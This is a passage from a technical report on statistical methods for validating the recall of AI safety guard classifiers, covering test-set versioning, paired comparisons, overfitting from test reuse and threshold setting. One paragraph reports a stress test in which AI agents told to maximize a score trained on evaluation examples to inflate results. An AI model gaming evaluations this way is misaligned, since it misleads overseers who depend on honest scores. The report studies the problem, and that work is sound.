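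FDA lists both documents as final guidance, so they are current recommendations without the force of law. But federal regulations do require manufacturers of some of this software, including programs that look for breast cancer on mammograms, to describe the testing methods and datasets they specified in advance. In April 2026 the agency refused to exempt certain radiology AI products from review before sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. In a letter quoted in Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency argued that clearance for one device may not show that a manufacturer is proficient even in the processes used to develop that device. The guidance covers only radiology, so a guard-model team that adopts the firewall does so by choice.

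### Changes that make a new version

A test-set version is one fixed state of the examples, labels and scoring rules, and a recall figure applies only to the version it was measured on. Any change that could alter a model's score creates a new version, which needs its own identifier and hash.

| Change | What the team has to do before comparing models |
|---|---|
| Corrected labels | rescore the saved outputs of earlier models |
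| Removed examples | rescore the saved outputs |
| Added examples | run the earlier models on the additions |
| Changed labelling policy | relabel every example, then rescore |
| Changed scoring code | rescore, and rerun if the inputs to the model changed |
| Changed population | draw a new sample and write a new claim |

A new threshold leaves the test set as it was. It makes a new release of the classifier, which needs a new test.

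After a policy change, the team has to check the old negatives as well as the old positives. If the policy on violence used to cover only people and now covers animals too, messages about poisoning a neighbour's dog that were labelled harmless become positives. A narrower policy is easier to apply, but it can leave too few positives to support the claim. A set with exactly 59 positives no longer supports a minimum recall of 0.95 if one of them becomes a negative.

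If testers add messages that one release missed in live use, the test set becomes biased against that release. Suppose two releases each miss 50 of 1,000 random positives, and 40 of these misses are the same messages. The testers then add 50 messages that the old release missed in service. The old release fails all 50 by construction, while the new one catches ten if it does as well on them as it did on the old release's original 50 misses. Recall on the enlarged set is 0.905 for the old release and 0.914 for the new one, although the two are equally good. The FDA considers it inappropriate to enrich a test set according to the software's performance on the cases. Known misses are useful for checking that a fault is gone, but they should go into a separate set that is left out of the recall claim.

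Correcting a test can make its old and new scores incomparable, even when everyone agrees that the corrections improve it. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, part of a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems in its benchmark of very hard mathematics. The hardest tier had 50 problems when it launched in 2025, and the corrected version has 43. A model that solved 30 of the original 50 would have scored 60%. Its new score would be 70% if the smaller set lacked seven problems it had failed, or 53% if the set lacked seven it had solved. Corrected answers to the remaining problems could change the score further. The difference between a score on the old version and a score on the new one therefore doesn't measure progress.

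### Rerunning the old model

To restore the comparison, the team runs the old model on the new version. Suppose the old release had a recall of 0.960 on version 1, and the new release has 0.945 on version 2. It looks as if recall has fallen. The custodian then runs the old release on version 2:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old release | 0.960 | 0.930 |
| New release | not tested | 0.945 |

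The new release scored 1.5 points higher than the old one on the same messages, and the old release scored three points lower on version 2 than on version 1. The team should publish all three figures. The 0.960 is still a correct record of the earlier test, but it is no longer useful for comparison.

Rerunning an old model requires a working copy of it, along with its threshold, its instructions and the software around it. If the model came from an outside supplier, it may have been withdrawn. If the team saved the old model's score for every test message, it can apply corrected labels to those scores without rerunning the model, but it will have no scores for messages the model never received. The custodian should keep the saved scores.

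Running an old model can also help explain a gap between used and new cases. If a release catches 98% of the positives from earlier tests and 92% of those added recently, its developers may have tuned it to the earlier positives, or the recent ones may be harder. The custodian can check by running the first release, which its developers finished before anyone had results from the set. If its catch rate is also six points lower on the recent positives, tuning is probably not the main cause.

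### Comparing two releases on the same positives

Running both releases on the same messages also makes it easier to detect a small fall in recall. Suppose the two releases give these results on 1,000 positives:

| | New release flags | New release misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old release flags | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Old release misses | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Recall has fallen from 0.95 to 0.93. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired results like these, uses only the 40 messages on which the releases disagree, because the other 960 don't help decide which release is better. If the releases were equally good, each of the 40 would be as likely to be a new miss as a new catch, and the chance of 30 or more new misses would be about 0.1%. If the same two recall figures came from separate samples of 1,000 positives each, the chance of so large a fall would be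 about 3%. Separate samples differ in how hard their messages are, which adds noise that the paired test avoids.

The number of positives needed for a paired test depends on the share that the new release newly misses, b, and the share that it newly catches, c. With d = b − c, a one-sided 5% error rate and 80% power, the usual approximation is

n ≈ (1.645 × √(b + c) + 0.842 × √(b + c − d²))² / d²

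For b = 0.03 and c = 0.01, this formula gives 617 positives. The corresponding formula for separate samples gives 1,743 for each release, or 3,486 in total. An exact version of the paired test needs nearly 10% more than 617.

The saving is largest when the releases make similar mistakes. In every row of this table, recall falls from 0.95 to 0.93.

| Newly missed | Newly caught | Positives for a paired test |
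|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.5% | 462 |
| 3% | 1% | 617 |
| 4% | 2% | 926 |
| 6.65% | 4.65% | 1,745 |

In the last row, the two releases' misses are unrelated, as might happen after a switch to a different base model. Pairing then gives no extra precision, but the team still needs only one set of positives instead of two.

Small test sets are poor at detecting falls in recall. With 124 positives, a fall like the one in the second row would change the result for about five messages, and five changes are significant at the 5% level only if all of them are new misses. Recall may therefore have dropped by two points even if the test finds no significant fall. The comparison also can't replace the recall claim, because a new release can be clearly better than the old one while both are below the minimum.

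For medical software, FDA recommends that manufacturers compare a new device with the marketed device they claim it is equivalent to, on the same dataset if possible. A guard-model team could similarly run both its old and new releases on positives that nobody has used before. That takes about 620 new positives for each release, which at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 are spread among about six million messages. Reusing the old set avoids that work and lets the team compare many releases. But developers learn something from every result, so each new release depends a little more on the positives used to test it.

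## Why repeated use biases the measured recall

A guard model's measured recall on positives that played no part in its design is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but the errors average out to zero over many test sets. The errors no longer average out when a team reuses one set of positives to decide which changes to keep. Some changes score well on that set partly by chance, and the team keeps them along with the real improvements, so the measured recall tends to be too high. This happens even if no developer ever reads a test message.

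### Picking the best of several models

Suppose developers build 20 guard models, each with a true recall of 0.90, and the custodian tests them all on the same 200 positives. Each model misses 20 on average, with a standard deviation of about four. If the models' misses are unrelated, the best of the 20 misses only about 12.5 on average, for a measured recall of 0.938. That is about four points above its true recall, and the difference is due to chance.

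A test on 200 positives supports a recall of at least 0.90 only if the model misses at most 12 of them. A model whose true recall is just below 0.90 has a 3.2% chance of passing. With 20 such models, the chance that at least one passes is 48%.

| Models tested | Average recall of the best | Chance that at least one passes | Misses allowed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 3% | 12 |
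| 5 | 0.924 | 15% | 10 |
| 20 | 0.938 | 48% | 8 |
| 100 | 0.949 | 96% | 7 |

The correction in the last column uses the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances. As with the subgroups, the testers divide the 5% error probability equally, so each of 20 tests gets 0.0025. The chance of an error in at least one of the 20 tests is then at most 5%, whether or not the models make similar mistakes.

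The correction is cheap. For k models, a test that allows no misses needs

n ≥ ln(α/k) / ln(r)

positives, where α is the error probability and r the minimum recall, as before. (From here on, k is the number of models and j the number of misses.) For a minimum of 0.95, the test needs 59 positives for one model, 117 for 20 and 194 for 1,000. That matters because automated searches over training settings can produce hundreds of candidates, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning such settings on the test set as common practice.

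Real candidates are seldom as different as the 20 in the example. They usually share a base model and most of their training data, so they miss many of the same messages. Suppose that when one model misses a positive, each of the others has an 82% chance of missing it too, instead of 10%. The best of the 20 then has an average measured recall of about 0.92, which removes roughly half of the inflation. Some luck still affects all the models together, but it is as likely to be bad as good and gives the winner no advantage. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes earlier work by Mania and colleagues, who proved a general result of this kind, that the limit on the error gets tighter as the candidates agree more often. The union bound doesn't account for similarity, so it is stricter than necessary for a family of near-identical models.

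### When earlier results shape the next model

The union bound works only if the team settles the whole list of models before it sees any results. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out that multiple testing is easy to account for when the list is known and independent of the test data, but that this approach fails when the choice of model depends on earlier results. Guard-model teams' choices usually do depend on earlier results, because they test a release, learn how it did and then decide what to build next.

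Suppose the custodian reports only a pass or a fail, and the team brings out another release after either answer. Three tests can then go like this:

```
Release 1
├── pass: Release 2A
│         ├── pass: Release 3A
│         └── fail: Release 3B
└── fail: Release 2B
          ├── pass: Release 3C
          └── fail: Release 3D
```

The team builds three of seven possible releases, and the positives in the test set help decide which three. With a different draw of positives, release 1 might have failed instead of passing, and the team would then have built release 2B instead of 2A. A correction for three tests does not account for the four releases the team never built. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) calls this the "garden of the forking paths", a name borrowed from the statisticians Gelman and Loken.

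Repeated use can bias the measured recall even when the test messages are hidden. Allouah and Duchi note in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) that once the choice of model depends on the results, the model and the test set are no longer independent, even if no test example has leaked into the training data.

The union bound still applies if we count every release in the tree. Given the answers so far, the team's next release depends only on things unrelated to the test set, such as its training data and its engineers' habits. Each position in the tree therefore holds one release that the team could in principle have written down beforehand. In the version that Dwork and colleagues proved, an analysis with probability β of going wrong on fresh data has probability at most 2^b × β of going wrong after b bits of feedback from the same data.

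The number of positives needed depends on how much each answer can reveal. The table gives this number for five tests, with a minimum recall of 0.95 and no misses allowed.

| What developers learn after each test | Models in the tree | Positives needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all five models fixed in advance) | 5 | 90 |
| Pass or fail | 31 | 126 |
| Number of misses | about 93 billion | 551 |
| Which positives the model missed | at least 2^n | no number is enough |

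In the last row, n positives allow 2^n different lists of misses. A model with a recall of 0.95 has a 0.95^n chance of catching all n. The total, 2^n × 0.95^n, grows with n, so adding positives never brings it below 5%.

With these sample sizes, the claim remains valid however the developers use the test results, and ordinary developers may bias the recall only a little even with far fewer positives. The tree can also be smaller than it looks. If the team stops at the first pass and may run at most five tests, it tests again only after a failure, so the tree has a single path of five releases and 90 positives are enough.

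### How fast the error can grow

The size of the tree also determines how the error grows with the number of tests. Bertran and colleagues give the general form. If the tree contains M possible models, then with probability at least 1 − δ every one of them has a measured score within

√(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

of its true score on n examples. For a fixed list, M is k, so the error is of order √(log k / n). For a tree of yes-or-no answers, M is about 2^k. The logarithm of 2^k is proportional to k, so the limit rises to order √(k/n).

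Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, contrast the same two rates. Going from 10 models to 1,000 multiplies the first by 1.7 and the second by 10. Keeping the error constant would require a test set three times as large under the first rate and 100 times as large under the second.

A developer who receives only scores can reach the worse rate. Suppose the guard model cannot reliably classify a large group of messages, and the developer classifies each one by a meaningless rule, such as flagging it if a hash of its text is even. On new messages, any such rule catches half of the group's positives. On 1,000 test positives from the group, it catches slightly more or fewer than half by chance. The developer tests many of these rules, keeps those that scored above half, and reverses those that scored below. The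 final model flags a message if most of the resulting rules flag it.

Each rule favours the test positives by an amount of order 1/√n. Over k rules, this advantage grows in proportion to k, while the random variation in the vote grows only in proportion to √k. The final model therefore catches a share of the test positives close to Φ(√(2k/(πn))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Meaningless rules tested | Best single rule on 1,000 test positives | Majority vote on the same positives | Recall on new positives |
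|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

The middle columns show the two rates. Picking the best rule raises measured recall little after the first hundred rules, but combining the rules inflates it by 29 points.

Only the last model in this procedure depends on earlier results, since the developer could have written all the hash rules in advance. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, stress that a single adaptive step is enough to cause bias. In a similar example with random numbers in their appendix, an analyst checks whether each of d attributes has a positive or negative average in n samples, then uses those signs to combine all the attributes. The true average of the combination is zero, but its expected average on the samples is √(2d/(πn)), the same expression as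 in the vote.

### Why only the positives count

For recall, n in these formulas is the number of positives, not the size of the whole test set. The theory in the 2014 paper by Dwork and colleagues covers the average, over n independent examples, of any quantity between 0 and 1. Recall is an average of this kind, taken over the positives, where each positive counts as 1 if the model flags it and 0 if the model misses it. If the messages are independent draws from traffic, the positives among them are independent draws from the population of positives, so the theory applies with n equal to the number of positives.

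A test set of 10,000 messages with 100 positives therefore has an n of 10,000 for accuracy but only 100 for recall. Both error rates are ten times as large for recall. A team can easily overfit to the test set on recall, the one figure in its safety claim, even if overfitting on accuracy is hard.

A developer can't inflate measured recall using positives that every version of the model catches, so Feldman and colleagues suggest reading n as the number of examples that are hard to classify. Suppose the guard model always catches 900 of 1,000 test positives and classifies the other 100 with a hash rule that catches half of such cases on average, so its true recall is 0.95. After 100 tests of different rules, the majority vote catches about 79 of the 100 uncertain positives. Measured recall is then 0.979, and the ordinary exact lower bound is 0.970, which is two points above the true recall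 even though the custodian has released only 100 scores.

### Two answers or a thousand

It is harder to inflate a score through repeated testing when each example has many possible labels. Feldman and colleagues prove this for an analyst who starts with no information about which of m labels is correct. If the analyst runs k tests on n examples, and k is below roughly n/m, the worst-case bias is at most of order √(k/(mn)), ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of tests needed to reach a given bias therefore grows at least in proportion to m. They suspect that additional labels reduce the bias even more than this bound shows, because their best efficient attack achieves a bias of only about √(k/(m²n)).

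They also attacked ImageNet, a benchmark with 50,000 test images in 1,000 categories. An attacker with no prior knowledge would have to guess among all 1,000 labels. A model that is already about 75% accurate narrows the choice, because the right label is usually among its top few predictions. Even with this help, the strongest attack inflated accuracy by only about three percentage points after 5,000 tests.

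A guard model that either flags a message or passes it has only two classes, so it lacks the protection that many classes give against overfitting to a reused test set. It would have some protection if the test counted a positive as caught only when the model also named the right category of harm, such as one of Llama Guard 4's thirteen. If any flag counts as a catch, reassuring results from ImageNet are weak evidence that the measured recall is unbiased, because ImageNet has many classes.

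Detailed reports give developers more to exploit than a single figure. Allouah and Duchi measured the difference using stored results from four language-model benchmarks. They split each benchmark's questions into a part an attacker could use repeatedly and a held-out part. The attacker submitted thousands of "routers", each of which used a random rule to assign every question to one of two models, and then combined the most promising rules by majority vote into a final router.

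Under the first reporting scheme, the attacker saw an overall score only when a router set a new record. Under the second, it saw a router's score on each task, unless an earlier entry had done at least as well on every task and better on one. The final router often ranked first among the real models on the reused questions, but never on the held-out questions. On average, these false wins occurred in 48.5% of trials under the first scheme and 95.2% under the second. On the HELM Lite benchmark, the rates were 0.8% and 99.2%.

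The attack used 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on the fourth, and no guard-model team would send that many by accident. Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. But a report that gives a recall figure for each of thirteen categories has the same structure as their second scheme, and some of those categories may contain only a few dozen positives.

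### An experiment with random data

Developers can also overfit a test set while following what looks like good practice. The 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues shows this with artificial data. An analyst has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples (the paper's term for test data). Each example has 10,000 random numbers as attributes and a label decided by a coin flip, so no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%.

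The analyst measures each attribute's correlation with the label in the training data, then checks it on the holdout data. They keep an attribute only if both correlations have the same sign and are at least one standard deviation from zero. From the remaining attributes, the analyst selects the 500 with the strongest training correlations and predicts each label by combining their votes.

The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both the training data and the holdout data, averaged over 100 repetitions. Its accuracy on fresh data was 50%.

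The 13 points come from adding up many small chance correlations. About 5% of random attributes pass the check by luck, which is roughly 500 out of 10,000. On the holdout data, each of these is shifted towards the right label by about 1.5 standard errors, or 0.015 on the attribute's own scale. That is far too little to notice in one attribute. But the sum of all 500 is shifted by 7.6, with a standard deviation of 22.4, and a normal variable with that shift and spread falls on the right side 63% of the time. With only 1,000 examples in each set, the same procedure would give about 86%.

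The close match between training and holdout scores is little evidence that the classifier will perform well on new data, because the analyst had already used the holdout data to choose the attributes. Dwork and colleagues say that cross-validation and the bootstrap would have failed for the same reason. Thresholdout, a method they designed to reveal less about the holdout data when answering the analyst's questions, prevented the overfitting.

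A guard-model team would repeat the experiment if it tried thousands of extra signals, such as message length or the time of day, and kept each one that seemed to help on the test set. The test set would be independent data only for the first idea, though the team might describe it as independent for all of them.

### Reading the missed messages

Releasing the text of missed messages leaks information about the test set faster than releasing scores. Suppose a guard model with a true recall of 0.90 misses 10 of 100 positives, and the custodian gives those ten messages to the developers, who add the exact messages to a blocklist. Measured recall rises to 1.00, with an exact lower bound of 0.970, but recall on new messages is still 0.90. On a fresh set of 100 positives, a model with a recall of 0.90 would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of a perfect score.

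Developers who see the ten missed messages would probably look for a pattern in them and train the model on similar messages, which may really improve it. How much it improves depends on how varied its mistakes are. Suppose the misses come from several equally common kinds of message, such as those that use a particular slang term or disguise a request in a particular way, and these kinds together make up 10% of positives. Suppose also that the developers completely fix every kind that appears among the ten misses.

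| Kinds of message the model misses | Kinds seen among ten misses, on average | Measured recall after the fix | True recall after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.989 |
| 50 | 9.1 | 1.00 | 0.918 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 0.901 |

When there are five kinds of mistake, reading the misses lets the developers remove almost nine-tenths of them, but when there are 1,000 kinds, the same work achieves almost nothing. The measured recall is 1.00 in every row, so the team can't use it to tell which situation it is in. The developers can still learn from missed messages, but they should take them from the development set or live traffic and measure the improvement on a fresh set of positives.

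Bertran and colleagues saw a similar contrast when AI agents developed the models. Their agents, based on the language model Claude Opus, wrote and trained models for eight machine-learning tasks. When the agents received only a score for each attempt, their results on the reused data stayed close to those on hidden data in all eight tasks. In a separate stress test, the agents could read the individual examples and their labels, and were told to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score on the reused data was more than 10% better than on the hidden data, often because the agents had trained on the examples meant for evaluation.

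The comparison shows what a capable developer can do with access to individual examples and a strong incentive to raise the score. It doesn't isolate the effect of reading the examples, because the stress test also used more aggressive instructions and, in five tasks, smaller evaluation sets (in one case 200 examples instead of 5,000).

### Setting the threshold on the test positives

Some uses of the test positives do not invalidate the claim. Choosing a threshold on them is a good case for checking the argument, because it seems to break the rule against tuning on the test set. Suppose that, under the registered plan, the custodian scores all 336 positives and sets the threshold so that the guard model misses exactly ten.

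Measured recall is then 326/336, or 0.970, regardless of the model's quality, so it cannot show that one model is better than another. A classifier that assigned random scores would also reach 0.970, but it would flag about 97% of the harmless messages too. Any difference in quality shows up in the false-positive rate, which the custodian can still measure on the test negatives because they were not used to set the threshold.

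The lower bound for recall remains valid. The custodian's threshold is the eleventh-lowest score among the 336 test positives. Let t be the score that exactly 5% of all positives in the population fall below, so that a threshold of t gives a true recall of 0.95. True recall is below 0.95 only if the custodian's threshold is higher than t, which happens only if ten or fewer test positives score below t. Each positive has a 5% chance of scoring below t, so the probability of this is the binomial sum for ten or fewer misses among 336 at a recall of 0.95, which is just under 5%. The calculation is the same for a threshold fixed before the test.

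A rule that misses exactly j of n positives sets the threshold at the (j + 1)th lowest score among those positives, an order statistic. Over repeated test sets, the true recall at that threshold follows a beta distribution with parameters n − j and j + 1. The 5th percentile of this distribution is the Clopper-Pearson lower bound for j misses, so true recall is at or above the bound in 95% of test sets.

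The point estimate becomes slightly too high. With n positives and j misses, measured recall is (n − j)/n, while true recall averages (n − j)/(n + 1). With 100 positives and five misses, measured recall is 0.950 and true recall averages 0.941, and true recall is below the measured figure in 62% of test sets. With 336 positives and ten misses, the average gap is 0.3 points. A team that sets its threshold this way should publish the bound and explain that the threshold rule determines the measured recall.

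The argument holds only if the positives are independent, so ten messages from one user cause the same problem as before. The scores must also be continuous. A language model that rates messages from 1 to 10 will give many of them the same score, and there may be no threshold that misses exactly ten positives. The custodian can then set the threshold at the eleventh-lowest score among the positives and flag every message that ties with it. The model may miss fewer than ten positives, but the bound stays valid if the calculation still uses ten.

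The guarantee no longer holds if the team chooses j after seeing the results. Suppose there are 100 positives and the team looks at five thresholds, which miss zero to four of them. The lower bounds on recall are then 0.970, 0.953, 0.938, 0.924 and 0.911. Each has a 5% chance of being too high if the team commits to it in advance, but the chance that at least one of the five is too high is about 12%. The team will probably choose after comparing false-positive rates, which are lower at higher thresholds. If the test positives happened to score unusually high, a high threshold looks safer than it is, and the team has a reason to pick it.

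There is a harmless exception when the team has already fixed the minimum recall at 0.95 and has 336 positives. It may then look at the scores and lower the threshold to miss fewer than ten positives, because this can only raise true recall. It may not raise the threshold to miss 12 to get a sharp drop in false alarms, or raise the claimed minimum to match a lower threshold.

The rule also doesn't protect against selection among models. If the custodian sets thresholds for 20 candidates so that each misses ten of the 336 positives, all of them have the same measured recall. But a team that keeps the one with the fewest false alarms will tend to choose a model whose threshold is too high. If the team fixed all 20 candidates in advance, the union bound applies again. Each threshold then needs an error probability of 0.0025, so the custodian has to set it to miss six positives instead of ten.

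## How much inflation from reuse has been measured

Studies of ordinary model development have mostly found that reusing a test set inflates scores by about a point or less on large sets, and by roughly one to five points on sets with several hundred examples or fewer. The developer who combined a thousand meaningless rules inflated measured recall by 29 points, but guard models aren't built that way. None of these studies measured a safety classifier, so applying their figures to a recall claim requires some extrapolation.

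### New test sets for old benchmarks

Researchers have for years compared image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs. By the late 2010s, developers had chosen a great many designs by their scores on the same images. To investigate the effect, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets, following the original collection process as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. They reported the results in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) and an earlier paper on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*.

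Recht and colleagues attributed most of these large drops to a change in population rather than to overfitting, since the new images differed from the old ones despite the team's care. The main evidence is that the newer models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, as Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. If reuse had caused the drops, the newest models should have lost their lead, because their developers had seen the most earlier results. Mania, Miller and colleagues add that Yadav and Bottou saw no overfitting when they released a new test set for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

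A later experiment supports this explanation. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* reports results for eight classifier designs on CIFAR-10 images that weren't used to choose their settings. The same models scored 6.6 to 8.5 points lower on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new images from Recht and colleagues. Reuse within the experiment can't explain the drop, because the settings were chosen without the test images. The designs came out of years of work on CIFAR-10, but earlier reuse probably explains little of the drop, because the original test images made up only a sixth of the experiment's data.

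Whatever its cause, such a drop would harm an operator who relies on a recall figure. A classifier can lose several points even when people try to collect the same kind of data again.

### Thousands of entries in public competitions

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), largely avoided the problem of a changed population. They studied 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants compete to build the best model for a given dataset. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part and a private part, and entrants submit predictions for every example without knowing which part it belongs to. They see only their public score during the competition, and Kaggle picks the winner by private score at the end. If the division is random, both parts represent the same population, and public scores consistently higher than private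 ones are a sign of reuse.

The most detailed results cover 34 competitions scored by accuracy, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Private scores rose in step with public scores in all but one, where the split between public and private data was not properly random. Reuse should matter most for the best submissions, so Roelofs and colleagues analyzed the top 10% by public score separately. Any overfitting there typically inflated scores by less than one point. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, the top public scores were about one point too high. In a speech recognition competition, they were about one point too low, so a one-point gap alone does not prove that reuse inflated the scores.

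Roelofs and colleagues still found traces of reuse. They calculated how likely each difference between public and private scores would be if only the random division had caused it. In the four largest accuracy competitions, improbably large differences were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, which could not have depended on earlier feedback. With so many test examples, however, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

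Three of those four competitions had more than 50,000 public test examples, and the fourth had 3,171. Roelofs and colleagues excluded two other competitions with substantial gaps, treating them as outliers. One had only 90 public test examples, and the other had about 4,000 brain recordings in total, from seven people. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of typical competitions, but a guard model's test set may have a hundred positives, or many messages from a few users, which makes it more like the two outliers than the other competitions.

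Both 2019 studies also predate guard models built on large language models, and neither could run the same development process with and without reuse.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

A team at Delft University of Technology made that comparison in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, published in October 2026. The researchers trained 36,000 models, using eight designs on each of five benchmarks. For each design they carried out 30 runs, and each run had four steps:

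1. Draw a training set at random from all the data, and divide the leftover examples equally into a validation set and a test set.
2. Train 30 models, each with a random configuration, meaning a set of choices such as the learning rate and the random seed.
3. Pick the model with the highest accuracy on the validation set and the model with the highest accuracy on the test set.
4. Compare the accuracy of these two models on the test set.

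The gap in step 4 can't be negative, because the test-set winner is the model with the highest test score. The validation and test sets are the same size and come from the same shuffle, so models picked on either set do equally well on new data, on average. The average gap therefore estimates the inflation.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Average gap for each design, in points | Runs with no gap | Average gap in standard errors |
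|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 48% | 0.5 |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 41% | 0.6 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 20% | 0.7 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 26% | 0.9 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 13% | 1.0 |

The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the average gap divided by the standard error of an accuracy score on that many examples. If 30 equally good models made unrelated errors, the best score would be about two standard errors too high. The measured gaps are between a quarter and a half of that. In most runs with no gap, the same model scored highest on both sets.

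The three text benchmarks are the closest to a guard model because they have two classes and use fine-tuned language models. They also have the largest gaps when measured in standard errors. The Delft team attributes the benchmarks' lower share of runs without a gap to small test sets and noisy fine-tuning. The number of classes may also contribute.

Tuning all eight designs on the test set instead of the validation set barely changed their rankings. The order stayed the same on three benchmarks, and one pair of neighbours swapped places on MRPC and CoLA. The top design stayed the same on all five. The team concludes that researchers should feel free to admit to tuning on test data, but warns that a model tuned this way has an unfair advantage over one that wasn't.

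It also notes that for 35 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark, the average gap was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. That is less reassuring for a safety claim, because averaging over many runs reduces the variation between them but not the inflation from tuning.

The Delft experiment has two limits. It used random search, in which no result influences the choice of the next configuration, so the only adaptive step was picking the winner. It also measured one search at a time, while a guard-model team may build its next release on the winner and then search again on the same positives. The researchers tried a longer search, with 100 configurations for one design, and again found no gap in about half the runs. But they enlarged the test set to 10,000 examples for that check, which would tend to hide any harm from the longer search.

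### Searches that end with a worse model

Reuse can also lead a team to choose a worse model. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) calls this overtuning. It happens when a search replaces its current choice with a configuration that scores higher on the validation data but does worse on new data.

They reanalysed seven published collections of searches that recorded both validation scores and scores on a separate test set. They excluded the 38.5% of searches that had not found at least a small real improvement over the starting configuration. Of the rest, about 60% showed no overtuning, and in about 10% the final choice did worse on the test set than the starting configuration. Overtuning was almost absent from one collection but affected more than half of the searches in two others.

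Schneider and colleagues also measured inflation, as the gap between validation and test performance. They fitted a statistical model to 14,400 searches of 500 configurations each, on ten two-class datasets. The table gives the model's estimates of the gap in accuracy, in points, when a search scores every configuration on the same fifth of the data. Elastic Net is a simple linear classifier, and XGBoost and CatBoost combine many decision trees.

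| Examples available | Examples used for validation | Elastic Net | XGBoost | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The individual cells are approximate, because the model adds the effect of the classifier to the effect of the dataset size. They are probably also a little low, because the chosen configuration was retrained on all the available data before the final test, which should have improved its test score.

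These gaps are larger than those at Delft, partly because the searches were much longer. Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, may also have slightly increased the gap, although it reduced the severity of overtuning. Schneider and colleagues regard the gap as a secondary problem because a search uses validation scores only to rank configurations, but a claim about recall requires the score itself to be accurate.

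### Why the effects are often small

Different models tend to get the same examples wrong. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that two models were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been 62%. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on another 4.7%. Luck that all the models share gives the best one no advantage, as with the 20 guard models that shared most of their misses.

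Mania and colleagues calculated how many models, all fixed in advance, researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 images before the chance that any score is off by more than one percentage point exceeds 5%. The union bound allows 257,397 models. Accounting for the measured similarity between models' predictions allows about four times as many. The number rises to about 100 million under the assumption, only roughly true, that some images are easy for every model and errors on the rest are unrelated.

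The inflation shrinks much less than these multiples suggest. For equally accurate models, chance differences in score are proportional to the square root of the share of examples on which the models differ. That share falls from 38% to 15% in the ImageNet data, which lowers the inflation of the best score by a little over a third. For the best of 30 models, the inflation drops from two standard errors to about 1.3. The Delft gaps were smaller still, probably because some configurations were clearly better than others and won on both sets.

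Successive releases of a guard model may be even more alike than the ImageNet models, unless the team switches base models. Mania and colleagues leave open whether their finding holds outside image classification.

Developers may also limit inflation by responding only to clear improvements over the previous best score. Blum and Hardt, who designed a leaderboard algorithm on this principle, argued that this makes a test set last longer. Most random variation in scores then has no influence on what developers build next. If each new record must beat the last by at least one point on a 0-to-100 scale, there can be at most 100 new records after the first score, however many models developers test.

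### When a report gives several scores

The argument about clear improvements assumes that everyone agrees on which model is best. Suppose a guard model covers violence and self-harm, and its developers test three releases:

| Release | Recall for violence | Recall for self-harm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Release B gets the best score so far for a service that weights the two categories equally. Release C then gets the best score so far for a service that counts only self-harm. With more categories, a release can count as a clear improvement in more ways, and each improvement can reveal something about the test set.

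In September 2026, Allouah and Duchi worked out how much this increases the size of the test set needed. In their theory, developers submit k models one after another, and users ask for the best score so far under any weighting of d criteria. Both may adapt to earlier answers. For a fixed accuracy and confidence, the smallest test set that lets an evaluator answer reliably in the worst case grows in proportion to

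- log k, when d is a fixed number
- √k, when d is at least a constant times log k

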